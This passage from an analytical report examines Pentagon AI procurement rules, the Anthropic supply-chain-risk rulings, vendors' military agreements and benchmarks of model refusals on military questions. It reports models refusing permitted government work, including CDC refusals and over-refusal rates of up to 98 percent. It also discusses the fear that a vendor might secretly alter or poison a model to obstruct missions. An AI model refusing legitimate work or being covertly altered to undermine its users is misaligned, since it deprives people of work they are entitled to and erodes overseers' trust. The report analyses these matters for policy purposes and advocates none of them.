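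M-26-04 gives agencies some power to enforce it. Vought told them to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies must also give users a way to report bad outputs, which an officer who received the invented fuel figure could use. But the memo sets no maximum error rate. A vendor could reply that every model sometimes hallucinates, correct that one answer and change nothing else. The agency and the vendor would then have to argue about what "truthful" means, a dispute they would have avoided by putting a maximum error rate in the contract.

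The bigger weakness is that M-26-04, though it applies to the military departments, exempts national security systems. Vought only encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems "to the extent practicable". The statutory definition covers systems used for intelligence activities or command and control of forces, equipment integral to a weapon, and classified systems. It also covers other systems critical to a military mission, except those for routine business such as payroll and logistics. The Department must therefore apply the truth-seeking rule when it buys a chatbot to draft personnel letters, but not when it buys one to rank targets on a classified network, where a false answer could kill someone. For the exempt systems, Vought pointed agencies to the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI and to Directive 3000.09. A month later Hegseth ordered the CDAO to align the Department's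 AI guidance with the new strategy.

A second gap may be that M-26-04 does not cover Other Transaction agreements, such as those behind the 2025 awards to the four AI companies. Vought's requirements apply to solicitations, orders and contracts for procurement, and the memo does not mention these agreements, so a vendor's lawyer could argue that the requirements do not apply to them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026), which also covers the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, is dated 8 May, and the Pentagon's guidance is dated 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, told acquisition leaders that compliance was mandatory and attached three templates. An office that needs a model uses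 one to choose which disclosures to request, another to tell bidders what to submit, and the third for contract language. Offices may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

An office buying for a classified system can therefore reuse text that the Department has already approved, even where M-26-04 does not require it. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Clauses already in contracts would presumably continue on their own terms, but agencies would no longer have to include them in new contracts.

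### The January 2026 memo, sentence by sentence

Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) set out to make the military an "AI-first" force. One paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", redefines "Responsible AI". Its four sentences affect the two kinds of safeguard differently.

The opening sentence bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to give "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". This protects accuracy only from ideological tuning, which usually isn't the cause when a model invents a fuel level. Hegseth also left out the executive order's words about acknowledging uncertainty. If the reports don't give a fuel level, an objectively truthful response would state that, so a fair reading of the sentence protects abstention. An official who equates truthfulness with a straight answer might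 conclude that it doesn't. In a speech three days later, Hegseth defined responsible AI more broadly, as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the Department, according to LexBlog. That definition makes truthfulness a general aim, whatever the cause of the falsehood.

Hegseth also requires the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This requirement is aimed at content restrictions, but it is unclear whether it covers refusals trained into a model as well as written usage policies. An official could claim that it covers both, because Hegseth wrote of *models* free from constraints. A vendor could answer that it covers only the vendor's written rules. Vendors have reason to take the requirement seriously. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports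 that the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion on a broad reading of a supply-chain security law.

An abstention is not a usage policy constraint on either reading. The harder case is a vendor's rule that a qualified person must check the model's answers before anyone acts on them in a high-stakes decision. The vendor may have written the rule only because models make mistakes, but it is part of the usage policy and may limit a lawful application. Hegseth's sentence would therefore remove it along with the vendor's moral objections, and the Department would need its own checking rule.

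The remaining two sentences are orders. Under the first, the CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to produce "benchmarks for model objectivity", which were to become a main criterion for choosing what to buy. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for buying AI services, wording wide enough to cover integrators' contracts as well as developers'. The second sentence is the instruction to align existing policy.

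The accuracy deadline gives the Department weaker protection than the deadline for freedom of use, because it covers a procurement criterion rather than a contract clause. The Department uses a criterion to choose between bidders, and the criterion has no further effect unless someone also writes it into the contract. A clause binds the vendor for as long as the contract lasts. If a model passes the objectivity benchmark in April and a new version starts inventing citations in September, the Department has no claim against the vendor under the benchmark. It would have a claim under the clause if the vendor tried to reimpose a usage limit.

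### Speed, testing and waivers

Elsewhere in the memo Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research the word usually means making a model behave as its developers or users intend, which includes accurately indicating its uncertainty. On a literal reading, Hegseth was telling officials to tolerate some miscalibration for the sake of speed. He may not have been thinking of hallucination, but an official under pressure to field a model can quote the sentence against a tester who wants another month.

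The line on testing is also ambiguous. Hegseth ordered the elimination of "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, "test and evaluation and certification", and contracting. This could be read as an order to remove bureaucracy that delays testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes testing look like one of the obstacles. LexBlog took the first reading and described a call to shorten the time that evaluation and certification take. An office defending its accuracy tests should adopt that reading and point out that a faster test would satisfy the order.

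The memo gives such an office little time, because Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He made that, like objectivity, a primary procurement criterion, but did not say which criterion should prevail if the newest model is less accurate than the old one. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. The five principles of 2020 and the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are Department policy, so the board could presumably waive them, at least in part.

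Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, oversees the CDAO, which writes the accuracy benchmarks, and also sets up the waiver board, which can set testing rules aside. The Department moved the CDAO under him in August 2025, according to GAO. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the memo, argues that the gap between the power to waive rules and the capacity to oversee the results itself threatens the integrity of procurement, and that this gap will widen as retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrink the acquisition workforce.

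In June 2026 Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

### The benchmarks and the clause

Both deadlines have passed, and neither the objectivity benchmarks nor the standard clause appears to be public, though the Department may have issued either one internally. After Hegseth signed the memo, LexBlog noted that the Department had not yet released the contract language. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, described the benchmarks as forthcoming. In the spring, an official told Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) that contracting for AI was "a developing policy area". The General Services Administration has released an AI clause that agencies can use immediately, according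 to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

The Department has obtained lawful-use terms without a published standard, as in its agreement with OpenAI. But each vendor negotiates its own terms, and the wording determines which restrictions are removed. A clause under which the vendor "shall not enforce its usage policy" would not affect refusals trained into the model. A clause under which the model "shall not decline any lawful request" would cover those refusals, and would also forbid the model to abstain when it had no evidence. A drafter who cannot see the Department's standard text should find out which of these clauses it resembles before agreeing to incorporate it by reference.

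The missing benchmarks matter more for accuracy, because "objectivity" could refer to several things, including political even-handedness. Among the evaluations Vought's memo suggests is a test of even-handedness that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to praise a Republican senator and then a Democratic one, and compare the tone and the number of refusals. A model that invented achievements for both senators would pass. If the CDAO built its benchmark this way, a model could meet the Department's primary criterion for truthfulness and still often make up fuel levels.

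A better benchmark would include questions whose answers are in the supplied documents, questions whose answers are missing from them, and questions with false premises. The phrase "objectively truthful" supports this broader design at least as well as the political one. Nothing in the memo prevents an office from adding such questions to its own solicitation.

Holland & Knight foresaw tension between the new terms and vendors' ordinary safety guardrails and usage policies, and suggested that companies might need a "bifurcated product strategy", with a military version separate from the commercial one. Separate versions would make calibration harder to check, because the accuracy scores a vendor publishes for its commercial model are weak evidence about a version it has retrained to refuse less. The Department would have to test the military version itself or pay the vendor to do it.

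### What Congress has added

The waiver board cannot set aside statutes, so a safeguard enacted by Congress is more secure than one that rests on Department policy. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the House and Senate committee versions of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2026. Both would have required the Secretary to integrate commercial AI, develop frameworks for governing it and set up teams to manage, oversee and assess models. Section 1533 of the final act kept a team for assessing models and required it to develop a Department-wide assessment framework.

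The act's call for assessment supports calibration safeguards more than content restrictions. An assessment framework could easily include tests for fabrication and overconfidence, and the requirement is a good answer to anyone who treats all testing as a blocker. But Congress did not set an accuracy threshold, and it did not anticipate the dispute over usage policies, which became public after the act had passed. Executive policy and negotiation therefore still determine whether a vendor may restrict lawful uses, and a later Secretary could reverse Hegseth's answer with another memo.

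GAO recommended in October 2026 that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out the auditors' earlier recommendations on AI. It also told the CDAO to address its shortage of responsible-AI staff. If the shortage continues, the Department may have few people to run model assessments under a statutory framework.

### Does lawful use already require calibration?

A lawyer might argue that these gaps matter little because any lawful use must already comply with the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, these precautions include a duty to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. Dorsey and colleagues argue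 that "any lawful use" is in tension with these duties, and warn that language models are known to produce errors and may be unfit for something as varied as war.

Suppose a model identifies 100 buildings as enemy command posts, each with 95 percent confidence. A planner who believes that figure expects five mistakes. If the model is right only 60 percent of the time at that confidence, about 40 of the identifications will be wrong. The planner will have weighed the danger to civilians using an error rate one-eighth of the real one, even though testing the model beforehand would have been feasible. Under the argument for calibration, relying on such a model is a failure to verify, so the resulting attack is unlawful and an "any lawful use" clause does not authorise it.

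The reply is that the duty falls on people. The Manual holds that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons, and Annett and Giordano likewise want commanders to remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI. A commander can verify a target by having an analyst study the imagery or by sending a drone to look. If those checks are good, the attack may be lawful even if the model was bad, but a perfectly calibrated model is no defence for a commander who ignores an obvious hospital sign. So the law sets a standard for the decision and doesn't restrict which models the Department can buy.

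The reply is right about the contract. A vendor whose model hallucinates has not breached an "any lawful use" clause, because the clause describes what the government may do and contains no promise about the model. The law of war is even less help. Commanders are generally judged under it on their good-faith assessment of the information available at the time, so a commander misled by a confident model could hit forty buildings full of civilians without any use of the model being unlawful.

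Human checking also has limits, so calibration still matters. Suppose 20 of the model's 100 nominations are wrong and the analysts have time to check 25. If the model gives every building the same confidence, the analysts are choosing at random and can expect to catch five of the errors. If it gives lower confidence where its evidence is thin, the 25 lowest-confidence nominations might include 16 of the errors, and the analysts would catch those. The check also has to be independent of the model. If the model invented a fact to support a nomination, an analyst who reads its summary of the field reports instead of the reports themselves will see the same invented fact again.

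These limits tighten as operations speed up. One project in Hegseth's strategy is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the memo makes cycle time a measure of success. In practice, analysts with less time leave more of the verification to the model. When a weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention, nobody checks each target, so the verification has to happen earlier, in testing. The reply mostly fails for those weapons, and Directive 3000.09 already requires the tests.

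Once the Department has a test report showing that a system is right only 60 percent of the time when it states 95 percent confidence, a commander who has seen the report can hardly claim to have relied on the higher figure in good faith. A careful lawyer therefore has a reason to want calibration tests, but an office in a hurry has a reason to avoid them. The contract should require the tests so that skipping them would be a breach.

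Dorsey and colleagues use the law of war to defend content restrictions too. They regard Anthropic's limits mainly as legal risk management that tracks duties states already have. To the extent that they are right, an "any lawful use" clause removes no protection, because it doesn't permit unlawful attacks, but the vendor loses its say in which attacks are unlawful. A calibration safeguard mostly avoids that dispute. A general and a vendor who disagree about whether a strike is lawful can still agree that the model should report correctly whether anyone has seen civilians in the building.

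The argument from the law of war also covers only attacks. The January memo's goal is to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI, and most of them will never plan an attack. If a model gives a mechanic a false maintenance interval or cites a regulation that doesn't exist, the verification duty does not apply. For that work, the accuracy the Department gets will depend on what its contracts require.

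## What vendors' terms and agreements restrict

Nearly all the public terms of vendors' agreements with the Department concern how the models are used. One repeats a testing rule for weapons, but no known term sets an error rate or requires a model's output to indicate uncertainty. The full texts are not public, so they may include an accuracy term.

### How to read a vendor's side of the deal

A vendor's public usage policy is the easiest document to find, but it is often the wrong one to rely on. It binds ordinary customers, while a government customer may have a different policy, model version and filters. Vendors also change their public commitments. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its public policy, and in February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

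Claude is the best-documented case, because Judge Rita Lin described its safeguards in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. Claude's commercial version has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

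Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, keeps only part of this. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is also looser. By January 2026 it let the Department's platform partners use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Department used the model.

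Which version of a model an agency uses can matter more than the vendor's policy. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Lin found no sign that the CDC considered the refusals malicious or even negligent.

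Someone reading a vendor's terms therefore needs to find out:

- which usage policy applies to this customer, and its date;
- what exceptions the vendor has granted;
- which version of the model the customer gets, and what the vendor trained it to refuse;
- who can change the filters, and whether the filters block requests or only record them;
- whether the vendor can see the prompts.

Accuracy needs a separate question, because a vendor could answer all five questions without revealing whether its government model makes up more facts than its commercial one.

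### The two limits Anthropic kept

In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic based its public case against mass domestic surveillance on law and democracy. In the February statement, Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, for the whole population. Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. An "all lawful uses" clause could not have resolved the company's objection to surveillance that the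 law may allow.

Anthropic also made a reliability argument in the negotiations. Lin's order records the company's worry that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A tester could check for that by asking the model to trace one foreign suspect and counting how many Americans' records it collects unasked. But a perfect score would not answer the democratic objection, because the model could still track everyone for a government that intended it to. The limit is therefore still a content restriction, though it also addresses an accuracy problem that can be tested.

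Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, by contrast, was mainly that current models were too unreliable. Amodei accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and called partially autonomous ones, like those in Ukraine, vital. In an email to the Department on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

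Yet Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This objection and the worry about failure modes can both be sincere, but they call for different contract terms. The Department can answer the worry about failure modes with test results, but these can't resolve a company's objection that its founding purpose is at stake.

### Why the Department refused them

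The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If so, the two limits would have restricted little of what the military wanted to do. But Parnell's point about illegality does not fully answer Amodei, whose example was data that the government can buy legally.

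The Department objected to a vendor setting the limits at all, which Michael had called undemocratic. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

There was a practical objection too. Michael later declared that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. If they did propose that, the Department was right to refuse, because nobody can call for permission with a missile 90 seconds away. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policies.

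Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the court record connected the episode with the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. Lin noted that the record does not show what worried the executive, which could have been the law, the morality of the raid, or whether Claude was capable enough. The difference matters because a vendor that asks whether its model is accurate enough for a raid is helping the buyer.

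The last round of drafting failed when Anthropic refused the Department's terms on 26 February. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Department's compromise wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

### One dispute, two designations

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. He also barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Amodei had said the label was reserved for US adversaries and had never before been applied to an American company.

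The Department then relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision on defense purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Also includes "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
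| Court | Northern District of California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: upheld |
| Latest position | Set aside | In force, with a request for rehearing |

On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked the first designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation, which has therefore been in effect since March. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

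### The August ruling

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the company did not fit the definition in § 3252. That law targets covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

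The Department based its reasoning on a four-page memo Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence before Lin showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Department's systems. The weights stay fixed, and a new version has to replace the old one completely. By the summer the government had dropped the claim about mid-operation interference and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

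Lin pointed to the Department's own testing of future versions. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the Department and outside cloud providers give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. The government offered no evidence that the evaluations would miss a deliberate flaw.

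These tests are the closest thing to an accuracy safeguard in the dispute. The same comparison with human answers could show that a new version invents more facts than the last. But Lin was describing what the Department does, not something Anthropic had promised. In her order, she did not give pass marks or say whether the tests measure confidence.

The ruling also has a limit that matters to contract drafters, which is that the Department did not have to buy Claude or accept any usage restriction. Lin wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". However, the Department could not go on to label the company an adversary under § 3252.

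### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation two to one. Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The court was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

On this view, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. The court observed that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas concluded that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work the Department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority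 also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since made its case to the Department and lost. On free speech, it found that the Department had acted over a contract term, not over the company's views on AI regulation.

Taken literally, a test that ignores motive could cover calibration safeguards. A developer that trains a model to abstain when the reports contain no fuel levels has also designed it to withhold an answer the user asked for. The judges were considering limits on use, and a court would probably be reluctant to call honesty about missing evidence a "manipulation". Still, a vendor's lawyer might reasonably want the contract to list abstention among the functions the Department is paying for, so that nobody can later call it a denial of function.

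Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deception. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement must accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary", and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They are harder to reconcile on motive, because Lin found that the refusal to accept a contract term would not by itself have led to the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found that this refusal was the reason for the exclusion.

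On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On the latest public record, the § 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of the Department's systems and its contractors' defense work, but the § 3252 label, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott are no longer in effect.

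### Where the argument confused terms, training and reliability

Both sides and the judges used evidence about one kind of limit to argue about another. News reports in early 2026 quoted Hegseth as saying the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", but the two limits in dispute were contract terms, which could not stop Claude Gov from doing anything. The government's briefs in California also repeatedly cited refusals the CDC had received from a commercial product that the Department was not using for national security work.

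Michael's four-page memo mixed concerns about reliability with the dispute over Anthropic's terms. He warned of "drift", in which Claude would "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. He also said the risk had grown because the company insisted on its terms and was hostile in the press. Lin accepted that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. It can still become less accurate in practice, because enemy units move and its information about them goes out of date. That is a good reason to retest a model regularly, regardless of the vendor's public statements.

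Government lawyers feared that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it, so that the model followed the company's own "moral and policy judgments". This could happen in principle, and contract terms would not prevent it. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the worry applies to every vendor. A developer secretly trying to obstruct a mission would also do better to make the model's answers vague or wrong than to make it refuse, since users notice refusals. The best protection is to test the model's accuracy, which would still be necessary if the vendor deleted its usage policy.

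Anthropic contributed to the confusion between calibration safeguards and content restrictions by calling both of its limits "safeguards". Its usage policy also covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". "Not ready" sounds as if better test scores would make a use acceptable, but the same policy bans mass surveillance regardless of test scores.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. That phrase could describe a model refusing a request, a vendor cutting off access, or a technical fault. Content restrictions cause only refusals, and according to the evidence in California, Anthropic could not cut off access. Any of the three could leave an officer without an answer mid-operation, but a drafter has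 to distinguish them because each needs a different remedy.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its classified agreement hours after the Department broke with Anthropic. It agreed to permit use for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused, provided that use was consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The wording OpenAI published does not identify these protocols. A tester might argue that they include accuracy testing, but a contracting officer could just as easily take them to mean existing paperwork.

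The same published clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment. This testing requirement is the only public term in any of the agreements that bears on accuracy. It covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so it would not apply to a chatbot that summarises field reports. It also restates a duty the Department already had, and gives no assurance about how often OpenAI's models are right.

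After public criticism, OpenAI and the Department amended the agreement in early March 2026. The new wording rules out intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially purchased personal data, which Amodei had written about. OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further contract change before using its services. Because the wording refers to intentional use, it might not cover a model that gathers more about Americans than its user meant it to, which was Anthropic's reliability worry. The published amendment does not address false answers or overstated confidence.

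OpenAI relies more on its control of the technology than on the contract. It says it will not supply "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models, or install its models on devices in the field, where they might power autonomous weapons. It also says that running its own filters lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Amodei, who heads a rival company, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He wrote it the day his company lost the business, and he was discussing limits on use rather than accuracy.

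The Department accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto", although the company could neither see the prompts sent to Claude Gov nor block them. OpenAI gave up the contractual argument over lawful use but kept live filters that can stop a request. The Department may have accepted this because OpenAI had agreed to its principle that the law sets the limits, and it may also trust OpenAI more. But if the Department mainly feared that a vendor's software would stop working mid-operation, OpenAI's arrangement gives the vendor more means to cause that than Anthropic's did.

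The phrase "guardrails off" also does not specify which guardrails OpenAI means. The company could keep its safety training and still deliver a model that invents citations, or it could reduce refusals without making the model less likely to admit uncertainty. The phrase comes from an announcement, so the Department could not easily hold OpenAI to it.

### Google and the other vendors

Google signed its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. The Information reported that the agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly includes a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The statement therefore looks more like a declaration of purpose than an enforceable limit.

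The most important reported difference from OpenAI is that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. On paper, this gives the Department more control over Google's runtime safeguards than over OpenAI's.

The Department's control over "safety settings and filters" puts accuracy at risk if the term is as broad as reported. It could cover both software that blocks strike planning and software that checks whether a cited report exists. An official who wants fewer blocked answers could ask Google to weaken both, and Google would have no obvious ground for refusing one and not the other. The reported terms do not mention hallucination, abstention or confidence. Google might well warn the Department before weakening a citation check, but that would depend on its goodwill.

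Less is known about the other vendors' terms. xAI, the maker of Grok, reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026. The Department said the eight agreements it announced in May were for lawful operational use, but it published almost none of their terms.

| Vendor | Publicly known limits on use | Who may change the filters | Publicly known term on accuracy |
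|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (before its exclusion) | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Not fully known; Claude Gov's monitor could not block requests | None |
| OpenAI | Lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI, by its own account | Testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, repeated from Directive 3000.09 |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement of unintended uses | Google, reportedly at the government's request | None reported |
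| xAI | All lawful uses, according to press reports | Not public | None |
| Other vendors in the May 2026 agreements | Lawful operational use | Not public | None |

The gaps in the last column are limited evidence that the full agreements lack such clauses. Companies and officials published or leaked these terms during a public dispute about surveillance and weapons, and they chose passages relevant to it. A clause about invented citations would have interested few people at the time, so the full agreements could contain one that nobody mentioned.

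## Testing whether refusals can be reduced without losing accuracy

A vendor that makes its model refuse less may also make it less accurate, and no publicly known agreement with the Department covers that possibility. The buyer has to test the model before and after the change. This is difficult because researchers' refusal counts vary widely. Published refusal rates for military questions range from zero to 98 percent, and one model has scored near both ends of that range.

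### Why published refusal rates disagree

The highest figures come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells language models to military users. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and three of the company's own. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and their main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The company wanted realistic, common questions that a model was likely to refuse.

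Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". When it found one, another AI model sorted the reply into one of three groups: a refusal on grounds of safety or policy, a deflection (a generic reply or a change of subject), or an admission that the model lacked the information. Blank replies went into a separate group, because the researchers presumed that runtime filters had caused them and that a military customer could get those filters removed fairly easily. Everything else counted as an answer. Some of the results, as percentages of the veterans' questions, were:

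| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Lacked information | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

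The Department's complaint about refusals has a basis in these results. Replies citing a lack of information made up at most 0.8 percent of any model's responses to these questions, so almost all the explicit refusals were content restrictions. Blank replies and explicit refusals also seem to need different remedies. Changing a filter might eliminate Claude's blank replies, but GPT-5.2's refusals probably come from its training.

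The "answered" column is much less informative, because nobody checked whether the answers were right. Even a vague reply would count as an answer if it contained none of the listed phrases. The researchers had tried using an AI judge alone, but it often marked full answers as refusals because the subject matter triggered its safety training.

Refusal rates also depend on the model's settings. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58 percent of the questions with step-by-step reasoning off and 17 percent with it on. A refusal rate therefore means little unless the tester records the settings used.

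The lowest refusal rates come from *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Virginia Tech study that tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the right answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The highest refusal rate was 1.7 percent, or nine questions, and most models refused none. Average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 percent.

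GPT-5 Mini refused 95 percent of the veterans' questions and none of those in ARMOR, mainly because the two teams chose their questions differently. EdgeRunner wanted questions that models were likely to refuse. The Virginia Tech team screened its questions by hand to avoid violence, so that keywords would not trigger safety filters. It also asked models to pick the correct rule from three options, which is a much milder request than asking for help with an operation. Neither result shows how often a model would refuse an officer's everyday requests.

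ARMOR is also a poor test of abstention. Every question has an answer in official doctrine, and Johns and colleagues counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal. This design is reasonable for testing knowledge of the rules, but it doesn't penalize a model for always guessing instead of abstaining, or give it credit for identifying a missing fact.

Requests from real users would be a better guide to everyday refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer networks against professional attackers. The requests were not selected for being likely to be refused. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them overall, including 43.8 percent of those about hardening a system against attack and none of those about analysing logs. These figures count generic, unhelpful guidance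 as refusals, so some of the recorded refusals may have been genuine uncertainty.

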